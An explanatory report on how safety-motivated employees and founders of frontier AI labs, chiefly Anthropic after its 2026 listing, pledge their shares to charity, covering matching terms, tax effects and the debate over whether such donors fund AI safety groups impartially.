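# Safety-motivated staff at frontier AI labs and what they do with their equity

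## Lab equity, its owners and the dispute over their giving

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees joined because they fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill on a very large scale, and they think careful people inside the leading companies can make such outcomes less likely. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which have risen so steeply that many of these safety-motivated employees are now rich, at least on paper. A good number have promised to give much of this wealth away. Some of it is likely to go to AI safety organisations, including groups that test the labs' models, press for regulation or campaign for a halt to development. People who follow the field disagree about whether these donors can fund such work impartially.

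### From a share grant to a charitable gift

An employee's equity usually comes as shares or as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed at the time of the grant. The grant vests, meaning that the employee gains ownership in instalments while still at the company, commonly over four years. Employees who joined when the company was small received their equity at a low share price, which is how a researcher can end up with equity worth far more than a career's salary.

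A private company's shares have no open market, so staff usually sell them through a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy shares at a set price during a short window. In February 2026 Anthropic opened a tender offer of up to $6 billion for current and former employees, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Buyers reportedly had trouble finding sellers, since many staff seemed to think the company's $380 billion valuation was too low.

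Anthropic held a record initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, in November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts every option and promised share as if it already existed. The company had been worth $965 billion in late May, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. Many of its roughly 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

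Most of them have to wait because of a lockup, an agreement that bars existing shareholders from selling for a fixed time after a listing so that they do not flood the market. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, with earlier release possible after certain quarterly results. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price can change while they wait. It fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day of trading to $87.64 two sessions later.

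OpenAI's staff are further from a public market. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, and in June it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees to expect the IPO in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it had wanted in September (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has traded publicly for two decades and earns money from much besides AI models. Most of the argument about lab donors therefore concerns Anthropic.

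Donors who want to give shares away often put them first into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that can accept stock. The donor usually takes the tax deduction at once and can't take the money back, but advises the charity on when to grant it and to whom. Canelakes notes that these funds have no minimum yearly payout, so a donor can give up ownership of shares years before an operating charity receives anything.

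Many of the likely donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its adherents have long treated the risk from AI as a leading cause, alongside global health and animal welfare, so such a donor may fund both AI safety research and malaria nets. Transformer reports several links between the movement and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded both the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They are a small part of Anthropic's workforce, though, and Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario,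 the chief executive, have distanced themselves from the movement.

### Staff, founders and company

Press reports often combine money that the staff, the founders and the company control separately. In November TechCrunch estimated Anthropic's charitable commitments at $156 billion. Canelakes breaks this down into about $23 billion in stock that employees had pledged, another $53 billion in stock that the company would add to match those pledges, and roughly $80 billion in a fund that the company owns. Staff pledges thus made up about a seventh of the total, and TechCrunch left out the founders' pledge. Anthropic itself said in October that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That share covers founders, staff and the company together.

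Even the staff's one-seventh share is large for the field. Coefficient Giving, one of the biggest funders of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, AsiaOne reports. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme.

The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, though the promise is not legally binding. At the offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer had estimated it at $37.8 billion, so its value tripled in eight months without any founder promising more. Founders also have more control over the company than other staff. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US regulator before a listing, sets out a share structure in which a legal entity belonging to the seven founders holds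 a single share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The founders can therefore give away most of their wealth and keep that vote, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

Anthropic's own giving runs mainly through the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The initial stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the company keeps control of the shares, whereas an employee who puts shares in a donor-advised fund permanently gives up ownership of them. Anthropic says it chose this structure so that it could move freely between kinds of giving. It has mentioned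 large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers disrupted by AI, and has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a group that argues for safeguards on AI. When it announced the July gift, Anthropic (2026) listed policies it wants, including a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and tighter export controls on advanced chips. It also said that neither donation could be used to influence an election. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) adds that Public First Action supports two committees that give to candidates of both parties, so the restriction applies to Anthropic's money but not to other donors' money.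 Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future, which generally opposes strict AI regulation and is backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Here too, personal and corporate money are easy to confuse. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on elections. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works on money in politics, combines money from companies and individuals in a total of more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It counts both Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms with a clear interest in how governments regulate AI, although the two camps are paying to promote opposite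 policies.

The dispute over impartial donors concerns the staff and the founders. A company's gifts raise a different issue because its directors answer to shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Employees and founders have no such duty when they give their own shares to charity, and the case for trusting them rests on who they are and what they have given up.

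### The favourable argument and its rival

Suppose that two projects would reduce the risk from AI by the same amount, and that one of them would also hurt a lab's business, for instance by winning binding limits, which are legal restrictions on developing or releasing AI that a lab cannot waive for itself. Philanthropy tilts toward the labs if the project that hurts business gets less money for that reason. The argument that lab donors show no such tilt has four premises:

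1. Frontier labs attract people who are unusually worried about the risks of AI.
2. Those people commit much of their equity to charity.
3. The commitment removes most of their financial interest in the lab's success.
4. When they give, they follow their concern about risk.

Their philanthropy, on this argument, is not tilted toward the labs.

The favourable view starts from self-selection, the way a group comes to differ from the population because people choose whether to enter it, stay in it or leave it. A company whose founders talk openly about catastrophe will draw applicants who take the subject seriously. The pledges are a sign of sincerity, since a person who cared mainly about money would keep it, and they also reduce what the donor stands to lose. Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares moves $8 million of them into a donor-advised fund. If the share price halves, she loses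 $1 million of her own money instead of $5 million. Her private stake, meaning what she gains or loses for her own use when the company's value changes, has shrunk by four fifths. On the favourable view, she then has little financial reason to make grants that conflict with her concern about risk.

Some critics of effective altruism accept that Anthropic's employees have good motives. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply attacked the movement, told Transformer that they seem "very smart and morally motivated" and that he trusts most of them to honour their pledges.

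The rival view answers each premise with one of its own:

1. Labs attract and keep people who think that building frontier AI is defensible; those who think it too dangerous to build stay away or leave.
2. These people hold and pledge their wealth in lab shares, so the amount they can give depends on the labs' success.
3. A pledge therefore leaves them with an interest in that success, through the shares they keep and through the causes that the pledged shares will pay for.
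4. That interest, together with the outlook they share with their colleagues, shapes what they judge to be worth funding.

Their philanthropy, on this argument, tilts toward the labs even if every donor is sincere.

People who hold this view can agree that lab employees worry deeply about AI. They claim that these employees also believe the right response is to build the technology carefully, and will look for projects that fit that belief. The two sides also count the donor's interests differently. When the share price halves in the example above, the donor-advised fund also loses $4 million, if it still holds the shares. That loss is part of her charitable stake, which is what the causes she cares about gain or lose when the company's value changes. A donor who believes her grants could help prevent a catastrophe may mind that loss more than the $1 million she loses herself. Wenar trusts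 the donors, but he said that people in the industry will find its competitive pressures hard to resist unless some mechanism holds every company accountable.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, published a more detailed forecast in March 2026, before most of the money was available to give. It expected donors to fund groups that evaluate models, draft workable rules or study alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It expected them to give little to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that also wants development stopped. Groups that lobby for less regulation would probably go unfunded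 too. The forecast therefore has donors favoring safety work that labs find acceptable, but not supporting everything the industry might want.

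## Who joins frontier labs, who stays and who gives

Labs may attract people who worry about AI and also think that building it is defensible, so the first premises of the favourable argument and its rival can both be true, even of the same person. A researcher may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and conclude that she should work at Anthropic, where she can help make the models safer. A friend may accept the same estimate and conclude that nobody should work there. The two would probably give their money to different organisations, even though they agree about the danger.

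Worry about AI risk (how likely and how severe a person thinks a catastrophe would be) is distinct from confidence in lab work (the belief that a job at a frontier lab is a good response to that risk). Petitions and press interviews mostly reveal worry. The dispute over philanthropy depends at least as much on confidence, because donors who lack it are the most likely to fund campaigns against their former employers.

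Staff donors are people who joined a lab, stayed long enough to own shares, and chose to give some of those shares away. Joining depends on both how worried people are about AI and whether they think labs make matters worse. Someone who is worried and thinks labs make matters worse has good reason to stay out, while someone who isn't worried at all may join for the pay or the science. The workforce can therefore be more worried than the public, yet less willing to see labs halted than equally worried people outside. Staying has a similar effect if employees who lose confidence in lab work resign. Giving selects for generosity, which need not have anything to do with AI.

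### Mission and pay in recruitment

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who accept a job partly for its purpose. Besley and Ghatak had schools, hospitals and public agencies in mind, but their model fits any employer with a mission, which they define as whatever makes people value a project's success beyond the money they earn from it.

In the model, an employer needs a worker to carry out a project. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, e, and effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a minimal fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gets a personal benefit, θ, from success and chooses effort e = b + θ, so motivation substitutes exactly for bonus pay. If success is worth π to the employer and the worker has poor alternatives, the best bonus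 is (π − θ)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does. If the worker has a good offer elsewhere, the employer must match it, minus θ.

The size of θ depends on the match between worker and employer. Besley and Ghatak give the example of doctors who all want to heal people but disagree about the right treatment. A worker whose idea of the mission fits the employer's works harder for a smaller bonus, so both sides gain when workers choose employers whose mission they share. Two equally worried researchers at an AI lab can differ in the same way. One may value the company's success because he thinks careful frontier development reduces the risk, while the other thinks that success brings the danger closer. The model has no workers like the second researcher, but their θ would be negative, and they would demand extra pay to join.

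Besley and Ghatak note that giving money to an organisation is an imperfect substitute for working in it, because donors can't fully control what the organisation does and people like to take part themselves. An engineer worried about AI could take a job elsewhere and donate to safety groups, so her decision to join a lab is some evidence that she has confidence in lab work. They also warn that when employees are closely matched to an organisation's mission, the organisation becomes conservative and finds it harder to change course. Employees who came to build frontier AI carefully would probably resist a decision to stop building it.

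High pay weakens this sorting. In a simple model, a candidate accepts a lab's offer if its pay plus the value she places on the mission exceeds what she could earn elsewhere. To use invented figures, if candidates could earn $500,000 a year elsewhere, a lab offering $350,000 will recruit only those who value the mission at more than $150,000 a year. If the lab raises its offer to $900,000, it also attracts people who place no value on the mission, and even some who mildly disapprove of it. Worried candidates still apply, but so do more people drawn mainly by the pay.

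Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Of its more than 500 open jobs, about 90 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such large sums make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. The company has reportedly begun to ask candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted to the interviewer they would be unhappy about it.

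The question is sensible, but applicants give up nothing by answering it well, and Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. An early recruit who turned down a more secure or better-paid job gave stronger evidence of motivation than a later recruit can give in an interview.

### From candidates to pledged money

An example with invented figures shows how much the filters can change a group. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 qualified candidates are highly worried about AI. In a lab's early years, 40% of the highly worried candidates join, four times the 10% rate among the others. Among those who join, 80% of the highly worried pledge equity, compared with 40% of their colleagues. Later the lab becomes famous and pays more, and highly worried candidates are only one and a half times as likely to join as other candidates.

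| Per 1,000 candidates | Highly worried | Others | Highly worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Early staff | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Early pledgers | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| Later staff | 15 | 90 | 14% |
| Later pledgers | 12 | 36 | 25% |

Worried people are more likely both to join and to pledge here, so the favourable view is right on those points. But they are still a minority of pledgers in both periods because there were so few of them to begin with.

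The third filter's effect is also limited. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, much as in the example, so a group's share of participants can be at most about double its share of staff. If 14% of staff are highly worried, they would make up about 28% of participants if all of them took part, and less otherwise.

Pledged money is distributed differently from headcount because early employees hold far more equity. Suppose 130 people join early and 1,050 join later, and each early pledger commits $10 million and each later one $1 million. Highly worried people would then make up 16% of all staff and 28% of pledgers, but account for 38% of the pledged money. A survey of current staff could therefore understate how worried donors are on average when each donor is weighted by the amount given.

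To add confidence in lab work to the same example, suppose that half of the 100 highly worried candidates are confident in it and half think that labs make things worse. If 70% of the confident ones and 10% of the sceptics join in the early years, the lab still gets its 40 highly worried employees, but 35 of them, or 88%, are confident in lab work. Of the 60 who stay outside, only 15, or 25%, are confident. The first premise of each argument is then true, because staff at this lab are three times as likely as candidates to be highly worried, and most of the highly worried staff hold a view of labs that most highly worried people outside reject.

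### Evidence on worry at the labs

The real proportions are much harder to establish. Registrations for the effective altruism conference in February 2026 are a weak guide. Nearly 30 people from Anthropic registered, about 1% of its staff even by Fore's low count of 2,500 employees. Transformer notes that three of them were recruiters, so the figure partly reflects where Anthropic recruits. Recruiting there would itself make new hires more likely to be safety-motivated.

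Transformer also reports that Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell of Anthropic have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Of the three, only Askell is not a founder. The article says that dozens or even hundreds of other employees have almost certainly signed, but that is a guess. Signing is a sign of generosity and ties to effective altruism, but not necessarily of concern about AI safety, since plenty of people sign with global poverty in mind.

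Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks staff at several labs the same questions. The nearest substitute is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier AI companies released in July. The signatories warn that AI research may soon become automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed by September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

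Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its LinkedIn headcount, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signing rate was 9.8% at Anthropic (546 of 5,567 employees), 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit (199 of 10,219).

These rates fit the idea that safety-motivated people gather at Anthropic, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic's chief executive and several other founders signed, and a campaign that spreads through colleagues will do best where it already has the most supporters. The Google count mixes different groups of employees, since the signatories include a security officer from its cloud business. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so signing defied neither employer. Still, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir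 (2026) saved has 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134. A missing signature doesn't show a lack of concern either, because many employees may not have seen the statement by that first evening.

The statement is even less informative about confidence in lab work. As Mowshowitz points out, its signers ask for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. An employee could sign it and keep building AI, and the signers include both Dario Amodei and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in protest six weeks later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the text was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it immediately.

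Still, the signatories' comments vary widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague, Vie McCoy, signed while opposing any stop. People can have confidence in lab work and still want rules that bind every lab. If joining a lab makes staff less willing than outsiders to see labs halted, the gap is probably wider over proposals for one company to stop alone than over binding limits on the whole industry.

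Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people usually hold more equity, so if Marks is right, concerned employees would hold a larger share of the equity than of the headcount. But both men work on safety, and their closest colleagues are unlikely to be typical of Anthropic, which is also hiring 90 people in sales.

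Hubinger's estimate is also less unusual than it sounds. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10% when asked about losing control of advanced systems. The survey had no ten-year limit and came before most of the recent progress, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that fairly high estimates were common in the field labs recruit from, and that worry alone may not set lab employees far apart from other AI researchers.

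### One researcher's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was very worried about AI but had qualified confidence in lab work when he joined Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values its model Claude should have, and he explained his reasons publicly and in detail.

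He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's whole future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in this. He thought no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at an acceptable risk. He did not think its medical and economic benefits justified the danger, and the only reason he found for trying to build it was that someone else would otherwise do so. He supported global restrictions to prevent anyone from building it until people understood far better how to do so safely.

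Carlsmith's case for joining was that a frontier company can do things outsiders can't: run safety research on the most advanced models, set an example for competitors, share evidence of danger that others will believe, and support good regulation. He judged that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that they probably outweighed the harm it did by speeding up the race. He was less sure of this than he would have liked, but he didn't think the answer settled his choice. He gave more weight to whether his own work there would help, and he knew people doing useful safety work at companies he thought worse.

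One objection was that people who want AI restrained should work for restraint from outside the labs. He replied that restraint only buys time, which someone must then use to make the systems safe, and that labs can promote restraint too. He conceded that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent and that he would add to the problem. He also accepted that an employer can restrict what its staff say and gradually change what they believe. Critics questioned his decision to accept equity.

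Carlsmith fits neither argument well. He is the kind of person the favourable view describes, but before he started at Anthropic, his impression was that he would be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than its typical employee or leader. That counts against the idea that people like him set the tone there. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and he later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although the rival view is that someone who chooses to work at a lab will shy away from measures that hurt it. He wished he were more confident that the company would drop out when it should, given the commercial pressure to continue.

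### Departures and the case for staying

Several well-known researchers have left labs over safety. Geoffrey Hinton resigned in May 2023, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later (Fortune, 2026). Leike moved to Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee there. Moves like his may help explain why Anthropic's signing rate is so much higher than OpenAI's.

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He changed companies in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), and quit the industry in September 2026. In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that executives and senior researchers who chose careful words for the press expressed fear to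 him in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He said staff at Anthropic understood the danger well but were caught in a race to be first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic equity would have started to vest. He told Axios he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared what competition would make it do later. Earlier leavers had typically worked at their companies for years and had presumably kept their shares, so leaving cost him more than it cost most of them.

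Before resigning, he talked to many colleagues, and most agreed that the industry was on a dangerous path. He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese also carried, that they stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted that the race would go on and tried to do their own work as safely as they could. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified. They believed they might take part in enormous harm by continuing, but that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

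Staying at a lab is therefore poor evidence that an employee has confidence in its work. Some employees stay because they think the lab does good, and others because they see no better option. Those in the second group might gladly fund a campaign to slow every lab at once. However, Coxon and Benton had both already decided to leave, and people tend to notice doubts that resemble their own, so the two may overestimate how many colleagues share their doubts.

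Nolan reports that Coxon also asked other lab researchers whether they should stay quiet or call for different conditions. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the deep learning behind today's AI models, published an open letter urging every safety-minded employee of a frontier company to leave. Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the main goal of releasing the next model. He said he had once played down the risks himself because he loved his research. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it lacked time and people like them.

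The usual reply is that staying preserves influence, and Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. In the invented example from earlier, if half of the 40 highly worried employees took his advice to leave, their share of the early staff would fall from 31% to 18%, and people who worry less would make more of the decisions. *Pacing the Frontier* also drew much of its force from the fact that its signatories were still building the technology.

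The reply has weaknesses. Anyone at any lab can say that a worse person would take the job, however dangerous the work becomes. Staff also need to keep their influence when using it would require large sacrifices from the company, and Carlsmith himself was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic making such sacrifices. Staff can also have influence by leaving. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and Hubinger and Marks were responding to him when they stated their fears so plainly.

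For philanthropy, when staff leave matters as much as why. If only the five sceptics in the example resigned, the highly worried share of staff would fall only from 31% to 28%, but every highly worried employee who remained would have confidence in lab work. Donors could remain more varied, because people who leave after their shares vest can still give them away. These former employees may be the most likely of all staff donors to fund the labs' critics. Those who leave before vesting have no shares from that lab to give. Coxon has done both. He has no Anthropic shares to give, but he could still use his OpenAI equity to pay for a campaign against frontier labs.

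## How staff and founders pledge their equity

Anthropic employees pledge part of their shares under a company plan, and Anthropic adds its own shares to each gift. The company's seven founders have pledged a larger fraction of their holdings, but Anthropic has announced no match for their gifts, and any founder can withdraw. OpenAI has no comparable standing plan, and its staff have had to wait for the company to open short donation windows.

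### Anthropic's matched pledge

Staff who joined Anthropic in 2024 or earlier can pledge up to half of their equity, and the company adds three shares for every share they give. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each. Canelakes found these ratios in plan documents that Anthropic filed before its listing, and Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, advertises the terms for new hires. Early employees who had already pledged kept the better match when the company cut it for later hires. Anyone can give more than the cap, but the company does not match the excess.

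Before a charity can spend a gift of equity, the employee's grant has to vest. If the grant consists of options, she must also exercise them by paying a fixed price to turn them into shares. She commits a percentage of her equity under the plan and, once the company permits it and any lockup has ended, transfers the shares to a donor-advised fund. Anthropic has partnered with providers of these funds, such as Daffy, and contributes its matching shares. The provider can then sell the shares, and the employee recommends charities to receive the proceeds.

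Anthropic pays its match in Class N stock, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). These shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that trade on the stock exchange, but almost no voting rights. They generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's registration statement. A charity can therefore expect to sell them for the same price as Class A shares.

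Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that two charitable shareholders have granted Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him cast their votes. A donor who hoped that a safety charity would use its shares to press for changes at Anthropic would need to check which voting rights, if any, came with them.

### What a pledge costs the employee

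Suppose an early employee and a later hire each hold $8 million in vested shares and pledge as much as Anthropic will match. The early employee pledges $4 million and Anthropic adds $12 million, so charities receive $16 million. The later hire pledges $2 million and Anthropic adds the same amount, so charities receive $4 million.

Tax lowers the cost of giving further. Suppose both paid almost nothing for their shares and have owned them for more than a year. If the early employee sold her $4 million of shares instead of giving them away, she would owe 20% federal capital gains tax, a 3.8% federal tax on investment income and, if she lives in California, up to 13.3% state income tax. At the top rates, which add up to 37.1%, she would pay about $1.5 million and keep $2.5 million. If she gives the shares to a donor-advised fund and the fund sells them, nobody pays tax on the gain.

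| | Early employee | Later hire |
|---|---|---|
| Equity held | $8 million | $8 million |
| Equity pledged | $4 million | $2 million |
| Company match | $12 million | $2 million |
| Charities receive | $16 million | $4 million |
| Spending money given up, after tax | $2.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Charities receive per dollar given up | $6.40 | $3.20 |

The donor can usually deduct the market value of the shares from her taxable income too. She can deduct gifts of appreciated shares worth up to 30% of her income each year, and can carry any excess forward for five years. Since the start of 2026, the first 0.5% of her income that she gives each year has not been deductible, and each dollar she deducts saves at most 35 cents of federal income tax.

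The early employee would need more than $13 million of income over six years to use a $4 million deduction in full. If she sold her remaining $4 million in shares and earned $400,000 a year, she could deduct about $1.9 million. That might save her $400,000 to $700,000 in tax, depending on whether the deduction offset investment gains or salary. Her gift would then cost her roughly $2 million.

The later hire may do worse than the table shows. Many technology companies pay newer staff in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares on a future date. The employee owes income tax on the shares' value when they arrive, even if she gives them away. If the price has not risen since then, donating them saves her no capital gains tax, and the $2 million pledge costs her $2 million before any deduction. Charities then receive $2 for each dollar she gives up.

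The match makes giving cheaper for the donor, which matters for judging the donor's motives, and it also affects which organisations can benefit. One Anthropic employee has described it as covering gifts to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. These charities can do research, public education and some lobbying, but they can't support or oppose candidates for office.

An early employee who wants to help elect politicians who favour binding limits on AI would have to use money other than her pledged equity. If she sold $4 million in shares to fund a super PAC, the committee would receive about $2.5 million after tax. If she pledged the same shares to charities instead, they would receive $16 million. A donor who thinks the two uses equally valuable per dollar therefore has a strong reason to choose the charities, regardless of her views on AI or any loyalty to Anthropic.

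### How binding a staff pledge is

An employee who has pledged shares still owns them until she transfers them, even if she already considers the pledge settled. Whether anyone could force her to transfer them depends on the agreement she signed. The employee who described the match said their own pledge, of half their equity, was legally binding. Arrangements vary from person to person, so other pledges may be less binding.

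American courts do not treat every promise to a charity as a contract. Some look for something given in return, while others ask whether the charity relied on the promise, for example by starting construction. There is a stronger argument that a matched pledge is a contract, because the employee promises shares and the company promises to add more. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the matching plan among its material contracts. The filing shows that the plan matters to investors, but it doesn't establish who could sue an employee who changed her mind.

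Once an Anthropic employee transfers shares to a donor-advised fund, she legally can't take them back, even if she leaves the company, loses her savings or stops believing in the cause. In practice she still chooses where the money goes, because providers nearly always follow a donor's advice if the charity is eligible.

Neither stage commits the money to AI safety. An employee can satisfy a binding pledge by funding malaria nets, an opera house or her old university, and she can take years to decide. Even if staff commit much of their equity to charity, as the second premise of the favourable argument claims, we can't infer how much AI safety groups will receive.

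### The sums and who pays for them

When Anthropic's shares traded near $95, TechCrunch estimated staff pledges at $23 billion and matches at $53 billion. If every pledged share attracts a match, those totals fit about $15 billion of pledges matched 3-to-1 and $8 billion matched 1-to-1. Staff on the early 3-to-1 terms would then account for about two thirds of the pledged money, and their pledges and matches together would bring charities $60 billion of the $76 billion total.

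About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part, so the average pledge would be almost $9 million. That average would be lower if TechCrunch's total includes people who pledged and have since left. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, because a few hundred early employees likely hold much of the equity.

All these values move with the share price. According to Canelakes, the price varied by more than $30 in the stock's first three sessions. Canelakes's total for staff pledges, matches and the company's own fund fell from $156 billion to $144 billion in two trading days. The table values the shares behind each promise at three prices.

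| Share price | Staff pledges | Company matches | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $20 billion | $46 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $21 billion | $49 billion | $118 billion |
| $95 (TechCrunch's price) | $23 billion | $53 billion | $128 billion |

Counting shares avoids this problem. The company's fund received 846.8 million shares, which Canelakes gives as 5% of the fully diluted total at the end of June. On that basis, the staff have pledged about 1.4% of the company, the matches come to 3.3%, and the founders have promised 8%. With the fund, the total is nearly 18%, close to the "roughly 20%" that Anthropic said would go to the public good.

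Anthropic pays for the matches with new shares, so each existing share represents a slightly smaller part of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors before the listing included a non-cash expense for this giving. The expense records the value of the stock given away and reduces reported profit, although no money leaves the company's accounts. Investors who have no interest in AI safety bear most of the cost.

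The full $76 billion is therefore more than staff have sacrificed, but it may be a fair measure of their influence. Employer matches usually go to the charity the employee chose. If Anthropic's matches work the same way, employees will direct more than three dollars of giving for each dollar of stock they pledge.

Industry-wide forecasts are even less certain. In May, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, according to the Associated Press. Her estimate starts from company valuations and what people intend to give, both of which can change before any money is donated.

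### The founders' pledge

Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so their pledge to give away 80% covers about 1.35 billion shares. She calculated the value of nearly $80 billion using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, which was well below the offer price.

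In the registration statement, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They may give through charities, donor-advised funds or private foundations, and a founder who chose a foundation could sit on its board and control its grants.

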